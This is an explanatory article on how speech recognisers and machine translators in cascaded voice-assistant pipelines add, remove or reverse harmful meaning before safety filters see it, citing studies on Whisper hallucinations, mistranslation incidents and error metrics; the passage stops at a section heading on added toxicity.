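# Safety failures in pipelines that chain speech recognition, translation and a language model

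## What is a cascaded pipeline, and where are its safety filters?

A cascaded pipeline, or cascade, is a chain of separate components in which each receives only the previous one's output. Many voice assistants and telephone agents work this way. One program turns speech into text, a second may translate the text, a large language model writes a reply, and another program reads the reply aloud. Developers often add safety filters, also known as guard models, which are classifiers separate from the main model that label an input or output as safe or unsafe.

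A filter in the middle of such a chain works on text that other software has produced. If that text differs from what the person said, the filter may block a harmless question or let a threat through, and nothing in the text will show the error. This can happen without an attacker, because a single word misheard by the recogniser can be enough.

### One request from microphone to loudspeaker

Suppose a Spanish speaker asks a voice assistant *¿Cómo mato las hormigas de la cocina?* ("How do I kill the ants in the kitchen?"), and the assistant's language model and filters work in English.

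1. The microphone picks up the words along with the speaker's accent and mood, and perhaps a television in the next room. A front end then removes noise and detects where speech starts and stops. Liu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *X-Talk*, describe an open-source voice system that does this on the user's own device.
2. Speech recognition, the automatic conversion of speech into text, receives the cleaned audio and outputs a transcript. Tone, speaker identity and background sound normally go no further. Neither do the alternative readings. A recogniser typically weighs several candidate wordings and passes on the best one, so a near tie between *hormigas* (ants) and *amigas* (friends) leaves this stage looking like a certainty.
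3. The translation component receives the Spanish transcript and outputs an English sentence. The original wording stops here, with any ambiguity or shade of politeness that English lacks.
4. The input filter receives the English sentence and outputs a verdict, safe or unsafe.
5. The language model receives the same sentence and writes an English reply. It may also refuse, but its refusal rests on the same translated transcript.
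6. The output filter labels the English reply.
7. A second translation turns the reply into Spanish.
8. Speech synthesis turns the Spanish text into audio. It has no information about how the question sounded, so a frightened caller and a joking one get the same delivery.

Both filters sit between the two translations and work on English text. Translating a text into English and then applying an English classifier is called translate-then-classify. This arrangement leaves the last two stages without a filter. Translation software sometimes introduces offensive or abusive wording that was absent from the source, known as added toxicity, and if that happens at stage 7, the user hears it.

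Later stages cannot recover what earlier ones dropped. *VoiceGiraffe* (2026), a benchmark of hour-long recordings, compared models that process audio directly with cascades that first describe the audio in written captions. When a caption omitted or distorted an acoustic detail, the reasoning model could not recover it. A live system may also discard the audio itself. For recognisers not built for live use, Liu and colleagues' system keeps a buffer of recent audio and re-runs recognition as each new piece arrives. Once the opening words of the transcript have stayed the same for a set period, the system fixes them as final and deletes the matching audio.

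A cascade can keep some of the information in the audio that transcription discards. The same system runs an emotion recogniser, a speaker identifier and a captioning model alongside the speech recogniser, and it inserts the captions, which describe the last fifteen seconds of sound, into the language model's instructions. The captions can also be wrong, and a safety filter benefits from them only if it receives them.

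Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, puts the loss into a formula. Let A be the audio, T the transcript and Y the label that a system has to get right. The "acoustic surplus" is

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

where I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The recogniser makes the transcript from the audio alone, so the surplus cannot be negative. It is close to zero when the words settle the matter, as in sorting news stories by topic, and larger for sarcasm. Billa did not study safety labels, but the formula carries over. If Y is "harmful or harmless", the surplus is whatever part of the answer lay in the voice, in the room, or in words that the recogniser got wrong. No improvement to a text filter can win that part back.

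### Harm gain, harm loss and reversal

Harm gain is an error that turns a harmless source into text that reads as harmful. If the recogniser outputs *amigas* (friends) for *hormigas* (ants), the input filter receives "How do I kill the friends in the kitchen?" Harm loss is an error that makes a harmful source read as harmless, as when "I'm going to kill him" becomes "I'm going to bill him" and the text no longer contains a threat.

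A reversal turns a statement into its opposite, which can add harm to the text or remove it. Dropping "not" from "I'm not going to hurt you" creates a threat, while dropping it from "I'm not letting you leave" removes one.

Some recognition and translation errors are hallucinations, meaning fluent output that corresponds to nothing the person said. These errors are hard for later stages to handle because they resemble the fluent text those stages normally receive.

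### Why a good transcript score can hide a bad error

The standard measure of a recogniser is its word error rate (WER), which is the number of words substituted, deleted or inserted in the transcript divided by the number of words spoken.

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I count the substitutions, deletions and insertions, and N counts the spoken words. Take a sentence of ten words:

*You should not take both of these tablets at once.*

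Suppose the recogniser outputs "now" instead of "not": *You should now take both of these tablets at once.* This reverses the speaker's advice, but only one of the ten words is wrong, so the word error rate is 10%. Leaving out "not" also gives a rate of 10%. The transcript *You shouldn't take both these tablets at once* keeps the meaning, but it substitutes one word and deletes two. Its error rate is therefore 30%, three times that of the dangerous transcripts, unless the scoring software expands contractions first.

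The measure gives every word equal weight, but how much a word matters depends on what somebody wants to know. In one experiment, Billa read words from the last layer of Ultravox, a speech model built on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, as it processed audio. Only about a third of these words occurred in the true transcript. Billa then gave them to a second copy of Llama as if they were a transcript. When sorting news stories into four topics, the second copy was right 88.1% of the time, slightly better than Ultravox itself at 86.7%. When judging whether a text was positive or negative, it was right 51.3% of the time, about chance, compared with 84.2% for Ultravox. A few keywords are enough to identify a topic, but sentiment depends on negations and intensifiers, which are easily lost.

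A safety filter has to recognise, for example, that a sentence concerns weapons. This resembles topic sorting and probably still works on a poor transcript. The filter also has to work out whether the speaker is proposing violence or ruling it out, which resembles the sentiment task.

### How to score a filter

Two numbers describe a filter's performance. The detection rate is the share of harmful items it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Suppose 10,000 requests arrive, of which 200 are harmful. A filter that flags 180 of the 200 has a detection rate of 90%. If it also flags 490 of the 9,800 harmless requests, its false-alarm rate is 5%. Even at 5%, 490 of the filter's 670 flags are on harmless requests, because harmless requests are so much more common.

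In a cascade, the detection rate also depends on whether it is measured against the text the filter receives or what people actually said. A developer who tests this filter on clean English text will record 90%. If recognition and translation turn 20 of the 200 harmful requests into harmless-looking text, the filter will flag about 162 of the remaining 180 and perhaps one of the 20. The detection rate, measured against what people actually said, then falls to about 81%, even though the filter has not changed. Harm gain, where harmless speech becomes harmful-looking text, raises the false-alarm rate in the same way.

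### Why cascades persist

The alternative is an end-to-end speech model, which takes audio directly without requiring an intermediate transcript. Such a model typically joins an audio encoder to a language model through an adapter, which converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can process. In principle, tone of voice and background sound reach the part that writes the answer. Developers still build cascades for several reasons.

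One advantage of cascades is language coverage. Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Speech Modality Integration into LLMs*, point out that each part of a cascade can learn from the large datasets available for its own task and adapt separately to a new language. End-to-end models, which go straight from speech to translated text, need recordings paired with translations, which are scarce. However, *Ti-Audio* (2026), an end-to-end model for Tibetan dialects, translated speech better than the cascades its developers compared it with.

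The components of a cascade can also be replaced one at a time, which makes faults easier to locate. In one test, Papi and colleagues measured how much more accurately translations preserved the gender of men than of women mentioned in a sentence. With the recogniser Whisper and the language model Gemma 3 as translator, the gap was 26.1%. With Whisper and Tower+, a model specialised in translation, it was −3.9%, slightly in favour of women. Changing the recogniser made almost no difference, so the fault lay in the translator, and a developer could remove it by replacing that component alone.

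A cascade also leaves a readable transcript, which people can search and any existing text filter can process. But it records only the recogniser's output, so an auditor who has only the transcript has no more information about what the speaker said than the filter had.

The broadest available comparison of translation quality is Hearing to Translate, a test suite by Papi and colleagues, and it found cascades the most reliable overall. It compares 6 speech language models with 12 cascades and 4 models that translate speech directly, across 16 benchmarks, 13 language pairs and 9 conditions such as noise, accents and hesitant speech. Most of the recordings have no reference translation, so the researchers relied mainly on software that estimates translation quality, and gave the maximum penalty to any output in the wrong language. Only two speech language models, Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni, consistently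 came close to the best cascades and sometimes beat them. On clean recordings translated out of English, Voxtral scored 94.7 and the best cascades 93.6. By an earlier estimate, human judges agree with the metric 90% of the time when the gap is two points, and this gap is smaller. The weaker speech language models scored far lower, with Phi-4-Multimodal at 71.0.

The same results show how much a cascade depends on its first stage. The language model Aya Expanse did the translation in two cascades, one with Whisper as the recogniser and the other with SeamlessM4T. Both scored 93.2 on those clean recordings. On segments of YouTube videos, which are longer and often noisy, the cascade with Whisper scored 66.2 and the one with SeamlessM4T scored 36.6.

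These scores measure translation quality in widely spoken languages (English, Chinese and six from western Europe), for models with under 32 billion parameters. They give engineers a reason to choose a cascade, but they do not measure how often a cascade turns a harmless sentence into a harmful one. A system with an excellent average score can still omit the word "not" from a translation.

Results are similar for spoken instructions. On VoiceBench, which tests how well systems respond to them, *AzeroS* (2026) reports 77.52 for a language model given the original text and 76.05 for a cascade, so recognition errors lowered the score by about a point and a half. Most end-to-end models scored well below the cascade but did better on a second benchmark, where emotion and speaking style matter.

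The two designs also overlap more than their names suggest. Billa compared three openly available speech models with cascades built on the same language models. Ultravox and its matching cascade agreed almost perfectly on news topics, and when both were wrong they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Billa then erased the directions that predict text from the internal states of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. Accuracy on every task fell to almost nothing, while erasing equally many random directions did far less damage. Both models evidently form something like a transcript before answering, though Qwen2-Audio still behaved quite differently from its matching cascade. Background chatter widened the accuracy gap in the cascade's favour. When the chatter was as loud as the speaker, the highest level tested, the strongest cascade lost between 0.5 and 4.2 points of accuracy, while the end-to-end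 models lost up to 12.7. The models in these tests are small or have since been superseded, so the figures may not hold for the voice products of late 2026.

### Voice products in 2026

Companies now sell both designs, and mixtures of them. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced three models for developers. GPT-Realtime-Whisper transcribes speech as it arrives, GPT-Realtime-Translate translates from more than 70 languages into 13, and GPT-Realtime-2 holds a conversation and operates other software. The three models resemble the stages of a cascade, but the translation model does not fit between the transcript and the language model. Its product page, OpenAI's *gpt-realtime-translate*, lists audio as the input and both translated audio and a running transcript as output. Because it translates into only 13 languages, a developer who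 used it to put callers' questions into English would need another component to answer many callers in their own language.

ChatGPT's voice feature has moved away from the cascade. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the original version chained three models, for transcription, reply and speech, and information could be lost between them. Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, handled audio within a single model. GPT-Live, which replaced Advanced Voice Mode in July 2026, takes in and produces speech at the same time and hands searches and harder reasoning to a second model such as GPT-5.5. In September, OpenAI opened GPT-Live to outside developers, who can pair it with models and tools for deeper work, according to *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that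 a server still uses partial transcripts and timing to divide the continuous conversation into written turns, which the chat display, the analytics and parts of the safety infrastructure depend on.

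## How does speech recognition add harm to a transcript or remove it?

A speech recogniser can add harm by transcribing an innocent word as a harmful one, producing a sentence when nobody has spoken, or attributing television dialogue to the user. It can remove harm by replacing a threatening word with an ordinary one or by leaving words out. The best-known measurements are of additions, partly because these are easier to count, since any text produced from a clip without speech is an error.

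### Similar sounds and likely words

"Crab" and "crap" differ only in their last consonant, which many speakers barely pronounce. Background music or an unfamiliar accent can obscure it completely. The sound then fits several words, and the recogniser chooses between them partly by which is more likely in the sentence.

Older recognisers made this choice with two separate parts. An acoustic model scored how well the audio A fitted a sequence of words W, and a language model scored how common that sequence was in text. The recogniser then picked the sequence with the highest product:

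Ŵ = argmax over W of P(A | W) × P(W)

Suppose somebody says "now we have a crab and it's green", and the recogniser scores the match to the sound as 0.6 for "crab" and 0.4 for "crap". If the training text makes "crap" twice as likely in that position, multiplying each sound score by the word's relative likelihood gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for "crab" and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for "crap", so the recogniser writes "crap". Newer recognisers such as OpenAI's Whisper merge the scoring of sound and wording. A decoder writes the transcript piece by piece, basing each piece on both the audio and the text so far. It still favours likely wording, but developers can no longer adjust that preference separately.

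This preference usually improves a transcript, but it does harm when the training text differs from the kind of speech being transcribed, as with children's videos. In *'Beach' to 'Bitch'*, Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar (2022) collected 7,013 English-language videos (the paper also gives the number as 7,103) from 24 popular YouTube Kids channels. They examined transcripts from YouTube's automatic captions and Amazon Transcribe.

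The researchers built a list of taboo words by merging a public list of more than 1,300 offensive words with 76 that a psychologist had recorded children using. They removed words that appeared five or more times in the subtitles of 57 Disney and Pixar films rated suitable for everyone. Some of the remaining words still had innocent uses ("ho" in a video about Santa Claus), so they selected 16 that did not. Nearly one video in ten had at least one of these 16 words in a transcript. Two people then listened to 100 randomly chosen passages whose transcripts contained at least one of five highly offensive words, and heard none of those words in the audio.

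That rate is per video, so the rate per sentence is much lower. It also depends heavily on the recogniser. The paper's per-channel counts total 813 of these words in Amazon's transcripts and 57 in YouTube's. The errors included "rape" for "brave" in a sentence about Heracles, and "crap" for "craft". The researchers' list of likely causes includes background music, songs, baby talk, children's voices and non-native speakers of English. Amazon's software gave many of the taboo words high confidence scores, so discarding low-confidence words would not have removed them.

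An attempt to repair transcripts showed that a language model can choose a taboo word because it rates that word as likely. Ramesh and colleagues blanked out each taboo word and had language models choose a replacement from words with similar spelling or sound. The best model, Megatron, restored the right word in 25% of Amazon's errors and 28% of YouTube's. Its first choice was a taboo word in about 15% of Amazon's errors and 17% of YouTube's. Another model, BERT, rated "porn" a likelier ending than "corn" for "I love". Both models are several generations old, but any model that learns from adult text can acquire such a preference.

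A recogniser's bias toward common phrases can also remove harmful content from a transcript. The street name of a drug is rare in most training text, so a recogniser may replace it with a common phrase that sounds similar, and a filter that depends on the name will miss the request. The YouTube Kids study could not have detected this kind of error, because the researchers searched for taboo words in the transcripts, where the replaced words no longer appear.

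### Text from silence and noise

When the audio contains no speech, a decoder like Whisper's can still output whatever text is most likely. As a safeguard, Whisper's decoder also estimates the probability that a segment contains no speech, and the software can discard the text if that probability exceeds a threshold (0.6 by default). But this check is not independent, because the same decoder generates the text.

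*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) was the first large independent study of invented text in transcripts. It tested the version of Whisper that OpenAI offered in spring 2023 on 13,140 clips, averaging ten seconds, from interviews with 437 people in the United States. Some of them had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers ran every clip through Whisper twice, because invented text tends to change from one run to the next. They flagged clips whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more words than the person had spoken, then checked those clips by hand.

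"Careless Whisper" confirmed invented passages in 187 clips, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because the check would have missed any invention that was the same in both runs. Across both runs, 312 transcripts contained inventions, about 1% of the total, and 38% of those 312 included explicit harms. Violence, sexual innuendo or demographic stereotypes appeared in 19% of the 312, made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13%, and false authority, such as a presenter's thanks to viewers, in 8%. In one clip, a speaker described a boy who was about to take an umbrella. After that sentence, the transcript added that he had "killed a number of people". By these figures, roughly one transcript in 440 contained invented violence, innuendo or stereotyping, so a single user would rarely see one but a service that handles millions of clips would produce them often.

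Transcripts contained invented text for 1.7% of clips from speakers with aphasia, compared with 1.2% for the control group. Pauses seem to explain much of the gap. On average, 41% of a clip from a speaker with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for the control group. When Koenecke and colleagues allowed for pauses and the number of words spoken, aphasia itself no longer had a statistically significant effect. Very old people and non-native speakers, who may also pause more, could face the same problem.

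OpenAI updated Whisper in late 2023, and in December only 12 of the 187 clips still made it invent text. None of the 187 did so with recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI or Rev AI, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen the clips because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison favoured its competitors. Ramesh and colleagues had already found that Amazon's and YouTube's recognisers wrote text, including hate speech, for some videos that contained no speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, tested four other models on recordings of noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of the files, Funasr-ASR for 29.3% and a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-Audio for 35.5%. The paper's own system did so for 4.5%.

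Rates of invented text are much higher for audio without speech than for interviews. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 files without speech, from animal noises to silence. The model produced words or numbers for 40.3% of them. Two phrases, "thank you" and "thanks for watching", made up about 35% of the invented outputs, and the researchers attribute such phrases to Whisper's training on video subtitles. A safety filter would rightly pass nearly all of the invented text, although it also included an obscene threat.

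File length also mattered. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 of the files, Whisper wrote text for 52% of the one-second versions, 12% of the ten-second versions and 62% of the thirty-second versions. The problem also occurred when the audio contained real speech. The researchers took recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added noise before the speech, after it or both. They detected repeated or known invented phrases in 0.3% of the files with one-second noises and 44.5% of those with thirty-second noises.

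Rates of invented text vary widely with the sounds and the settings. On UrbanSound8K, a collection of city noises, one team reports a rate of 99.97% for Whisper large-v3. Another team reports 76.08%, but it counted only text that remained after Whisper's no-speech check. A product that removes silence and noise before recognition should invent text far less often than either figure suggests.

### What the fixes cost

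A voice activity detector can reduce invented text. It is a small program that finds the stretches containing speech and passes on only those. On recordings that mixed speech and noise, Barański and colleagues found that a detector called Silero cut the share of transcripts with detected inventions from 21.3% to 0.2%. The word error rate, which can exceed 100% because inserted words may outnumber the words spoken, fell from 104.8% to 8.0%. But a detector can mistake noise for speech. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) cites an accuracy of only 61% for Silero on a collection of environmental sounds.

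Wang and colleagues therefore looked for the fault inside Whisper. Each layer of its decoder has 20 attention heads, components that control which earlier information influences the next piece of text. Switching off three of them removed over 75% of the inventions on city noise but also made ordinary transcripts worse. The researchers then switched the three heads back on and retrained only those, using 105 hours of non-speech audio paired with empty transcripts. This kept most of the reduction in inventions with almost no loss of accuracy. When they retrained the whole decoder on the same data, inventions almost disappeared, but the word error rate on real speech rose to 100%.

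Two papers from 2026 adjust Whisper's internal activity while it runs, without changing its parameters. In one of them, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into separate features, to steer the model away from inventing text. The rate at which Whisper large-v3 invented text on non-speech audio fell from 86.88% to 27.33%, with what they describe as a small loss of accuracy on speech.

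Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, compared the decoder's internal state on noises that triggered text with its state on noises that did not. The main differences between the two define a few directions B, and the method subtracts the part of each state h that lies along them:

h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

α sets the strength. The "always-on" version does this for every clip. The "gated" version does it only when Whisper's estimated probability of no speech is already above a low threshold, 0.05 for large-v3. The table gives results for large-v3, with accuracy measured on LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings. "Rejected" means that the software discarded a clip of real speech as noise.

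| Fix | Non-speech clips that produced text | Word error rate on clear speech | Speech clips rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads retrained (Wang and colleagues) | 99.97% → 15.51% | 2.12% → 2.19% | not reported |
| Gated projection (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala) | 47.2% → 4.1% | 4.06% → 6.17% | 0.04% → 2.86% |
| Always-on projection (same paper) | 47.2% → 0.9% | 4.06% → 12.95% | 0.04% → 10.50% |
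| WhisperX, which adds a voice activity detector (same paper) | 47.2% → 5.2% | 4.06% → 2.67% | 0.04% → 0% |

The first row covers only city noise, and the others average three collections of sounds. In the second paper, the conventional detector let through slightly more inventions than gated projection, but it made fewer errors on speech and rejected no speech. Projection makes most sense when a developer cannot add a separate detector, or when the detector keeps mistaking a particular noise for speech.

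Developers have trained other speech recognisers, including Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper, on transcripts that Whisper produced. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) warns that this can pass on Whisper's defects, and fixing Whisper will not fix every system trained this way. Selecting the transcripts carefully may limit the problem. Distil-Whisper's developers kept only the best ones, and Wang and colleagues cite the developers' finding that Distil-Whisper invents less text than Whisper on long recordings.

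### Lost words and lost speech

Some harm may be lost in the rejected clips in the table. When software discards a clip as noise, the transcript is empty, and the filter never receives any threat the clip contained. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested the medium-sized Whisper model while varying the probability of no speech at which the software discards a segment. Lowering this threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 cut the share of non-speech clips that produced text from 7.85% to 2.89%, but raised the share of real speech rejected from 4.76% to 10.91%. The speech was read aloud from books, so mumbled or frightened speech might be rejected more often. The researchers suggest keeping doubtful segments for another attempt or for human review, though a live assistant may have to ask the speaker to repeat the sentence.

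Pauses can also cause speech to be left out of a transcript. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, compared six commercial services using transcripts from October 2023. In early tests, the default version of Microsoft's recogniser stopped transcribing during the long pauses typical of aphasia, so the researchers had to switch to a continuous mode. Averaged over the six services, the word error rate was 7% for speakers without aphasia, 13% for those with fluent aphasia and 21% for those with non-fluent aphasia.

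Short words are easy to lose even in fluent speech. English speakers often reduce "not" to a faint "n't", and in fast speech "can" and "can't" may sound nearly the same. The recogniser's bias towards likely wording does little to prevent this error, because "I can do it" and "I can't do it" are both ordinary sentences. Some services also delete short items on purpose. Mei and colleagues found that most of the six services they examined removed the broken-off beginnings of words, and some removed repeated words. The six people with aphasia whom they asked about this all preferred the tidiest transcript. Occasionally, though, a broken-off word is a speaker's incomplete attempt to say "no".

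These studies give much weaker evidence about harm removed from transcripts than about harm added to them. Koenecke and colleagues read the invented passages and sorted them by type of harm, but the figures for rejected clips and word errors don't show whether the lost speech was harmful. To measure how often harm is lost, researchers would have to start with recordings of harmful speech and count the transcripts in which the harm has disappeared. They would also have to count reversals of meaning separately, because these barely change the word error rate.

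### Background speech and the Heber City police report

A recogniser can also transcribe every word correctly and still mislead later stages if it picks up speech from outside the conversation. In December 2025, FOX 13 News' *Ribbit ribbit!* described a police report from Heber City, Utah, in which an officer turned into a frog. The police were testing Draft One, a program from the body-camera maker Axon that drafts reports from recordings. Sergeant Rick Keel said the software had picked up Disney's *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background.

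The circumstances are less certain than the many retellings suggest. The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) reports that Heber City's police chief, Parker Sever, told the city council a very similar story in late October. He had heard it from a son-in-law in the West Jordan department. In that version, the television was showing something like *Harry Potter*, and the report also mentioned a magic book that granted wishes. Sever told the story before Heber City's own trial began, since the trial had been running for only about a week on November 10.

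FOX 13 News says the frog incident happened "earlier this month", meaning December, since Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog* established that the FOX 13 article first appeared on December 19. Two departments may have had similar accidents, or one anecdote may have changed as people passed it on. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) repeats the FOX 13 version. MotorBiscuit says the incident happened during a traffic stop that the police had staged for reporters, but FOX 13 News says that stop demonstrated a different program, Code Four.

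In all the accounts, the error came from the sound of a film or television. A machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Police Report Error Claims Officer Turned Into Frog in Utah* (2026), says that the software hallucinated, but misattribution is at least as good an explanation. The film's characters do talk about people turning into frogs, and the recogniser may have transcribed them accurately. The report-writing model would then have made the mistake by treating the dialogue as an account of what had happened to the officer. Draft One uses only the camera's audio, so it had no video to show that the dialogue came from a television. None of these accounts quotes the transcript, and The Park Record notes that Draft One does not keep its original drafts, so it may not be possible to tell which explanation is right.

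The two explanations call for different remedies. A voice activity detector would not have filtered out the film dialogue, because the dialogue is real speech. A developer would need software that separates the voices in a recording and labels each one, and later stages would have to use the labels. Without those labels, a voice assistant could attribute a film villain's threat to the user, which would be harm gain even if every word was transcribed correctly. Deleting every voice except the main speaker's could instead remove a real threat made by someone in the background.

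A human reviewer will easily catch a frog but could miss a plausible line from a crime drama. Draft One has an optional setting that inserts obvious errors into each draft so officers have to read it closely. The sheriff's office in neighbouring Summit County tried the program with this setting on, found that the program saved less time than hoped, and did not continue. Heber City had the setting off during its trial. KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the city's police were using AI to write reports and to interpret conversations through their body cameras. When a driver speaks Spanish, the camera repeats the words in English. Sever said that investigations and interviews still need professional translators.

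## How does machine translation add, remove or reverse harmful meaning?

Even a perfect transcript can change its meaning at the translation stage, where the software again has to choose one wording from several.

### How a sentence goes wrong

The French verb *descendre* means to go down or to take something down, and in slang it means to shoot somebody dead. A person who says *Je vais descendre le chien* is probably about to take the dog downstairs. If the translation model uses the slang sense, the filter receives "I'm going to shoot the dog". The rest of the conversation would usually show which sense is meant, but a model that receives one sentence at a time cannot use it.

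A translation that uses the wrong sense of a word may look right to the person relying on it. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories*, a 2026 post on the interpreter's blog rpstranslations, recounts a 2017 traffic stop in Kansas. A state trooper used Google Translate to ask a driver "Can I search the car?", and it produced *¿Puedo buscar el auto?* But *buscar* means to look for something, and Google Translate turned the Spanish back into "Can I find the car?" The driver said yes, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. A federal court later suppressed the evidence because the driver had not clearly consented to a search.

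When software translates idioms word for word, it can add violent meaning or remove it. The Spanish *Voy a matar el gusanillo* means "I'm going to have a snack", but its literal translation is "I'm going to kill the little worm". Losing a real threat is the more dangerous error. The French *Je vais lui faire la peau* means "I'm going to kill him", but its literal translation, "I'm going to do his skin", seems to be about skincare.

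Insults often have no exact equivalent in the target language, so a translator may use something milder. If *Halt die Klappe, du Vollidiot* ("Shut your trap, you complete idiot") comes out as "Be quiet, silly", a harassment filter has little left to detect. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025), a study of Singapore's colloquial English, used human reviewers to keep culturally specific insults intact, but still found implicit ones hard to detect. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) reports that some translators built on safety-tuned language models refuse to translate harmful text.

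Negation is especially easy to mistranslate in speech. *J'en veux plus* can mean "I want more" or, in casual French, "I don't want any more". Speakers pronounce the final *s* for the first meaning and drop it for the second, but a transcript spells both the same way, so the translation system lacks that cue. A pause can also change the meaning. In Spanish, *No toque el cable* means "Don't touch the cable", while *No, toque el cable* means "No, touch the cable". Ropers, Dale and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Red Teaming in Multimodal and Multilingual Translation*, single out spoken safety instructions as prone to such reversals, because speech marks the ends of sentences less clearly than writing does.

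Translation software can mistranslate dialects and mixed languages when its training data contains little of them. In Chile, *Voy al tiro* means "I'm coming right away", but *tiro* is also the ordinary Spanish word for a gunshot, so the software could produce "I'm going to the shooting". Germans who mix in English might say *Die Kids sind im Garten* ("The kids are in the garden"). Software that mistakes the sentence for English could leave *Die* ("the") unchanged, and it would then read as the English verb "die".

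Unlike the errors in these cases, a hallucination does not start from something in the source. Like Whisper's decoder, translation software bases each new piece of text partly on the words it has already written. When the source has too little influence, the output can drift into whatever usually follows those words. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "I love being chubby", which was translated as *J'adore être une grosse chatte*. The word *grosse* corresponds to "chubby", but nothing in the English corresponds to *chatte*, which means a female cat and is also a vulgar term for the female genitals.

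### Mistranslations that reached the public

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post. The post showed him leaning against a bulldozer at the settlement where he worked, with "good morning" in Arabic. Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* quotes the original Haaretz report, which said Facebook's software had translated the greeting as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest.

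*Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (Magid, 2017) reports that a police spokeswoman confirmed the mistake. But *Mistranslated 'good morning' FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (Inquirer Technology, 2017) reports that the police confirmed only the man's arrest on suspicion of incitement and his release, and would neither confirm nor deny Haaretz's other details.

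The cause of the error is also uncertain. Language Log, a blog by linguists, called the published description puzzling, and one reader suggested that the software had picked up a rare dictionary sense of the Arabic verb, "to attack in the morning". Unlike an English-language filter, the officers had the Arabic text and could have asked a colleague to read it.

Six years later, Instagram's automatic translation added "Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom" to translations of some users' profiles. 404 Media's *Instagram 'Sincerely Apologizes' For Inserting 'Terrorist' Into Palestinian Bio Translations* reports that the profiles contained the word "Palestinian" and an Arabic phrase meaning "praise be to God". The addition looks like a hallucination, since the profiles mentioned neither terrorists nor fighting. Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, apologised and told the BBC,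 in *Instagram sorry for adding 'terrorist' to some Palestinian user bios*, that it had fixed the problem.

A translation can also get the people and the event right but mix up who did what. In July 2025, the office of Siddaramaiah, chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted a message in Kannada mourning the actress B. Sarojadevi. Meta's English version began "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday", according to VnExpress' *Meta apologizes for AI translation error*. The Week's *Meta apologises for inaccurate Kannada translation claims to have fixed issue* (2025) reports that Meta blamed its AI translation model and said it had fixed the error. But that Friday, according to CNN (2025), the translation on Instagram still described the dead actress as paying "his last respects". Neither version contained abusive language that a filter could flag.

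### Critical errors and the average score

Translation researchers call an error critical when it could seriously harm someone who relies on the translation. Ropers and colleagues use a list of ten categories of critical error, including faulty safety information and invented personal details. Five of the others matter most here, and a single wrong word or digit can cause any of them.

| Category | What the speaker said | Faulty translation |
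|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | "He's a gangly child." | "He's a bastard child." |
| Names | "Call Dr Rossi." | "Call Dr Russo." |
| Numbers and units | "Take 1.5 tablets." | "Take 15 tablets." |
| Gender | "My boss praised her staff." | "My boss praised his staff." |
| Reversed meaning | "The gas is not off." | "The gas is off." |

An average quality score hides such errors partly because they are rare. Suppose 998 good translations each score 95 points and two that have lost a "not" each score 85. The average is 94.98. Even if the two bad translations scored zero, the average would be 94.81, only 0.19 points lower than if all 1,000 were good. The gap between the best speech language model and the best cascades in the comparison by Papi and colleagues is far larger, at about one point.

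The second reason is that metrics often don't reflect how serious an error is. A common one, chrF, measures how many short strings of letters a translation shares with a human reference, so the score barely changes when a "not" is missing, as with word error rate. Costa-jussà and colleagues found practically no correlation (−0.06) between chrF scores and rates of added toxicity across languages.

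Newer metrics use neural networks to compare meaning instead of letters. Ropers and colleagues tested two of them, BLASER and COMET, on translations that people had sorted into correct ones, minor errors and critical errors. They measured how often each metric ranked a correct translation above a faulty one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. COMET scored 0.82 for minor errors and 0.80 for critical ones, so it often detected errors, but its scores did not reflect how serious they were. The researchers suggest that how serious an error is depends on how people use the translation, which a metric cannot measure from the two texts. For gender errors, BLASER scored 0.50 on text, the same as chance.

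### Added toxicity in 164 languages

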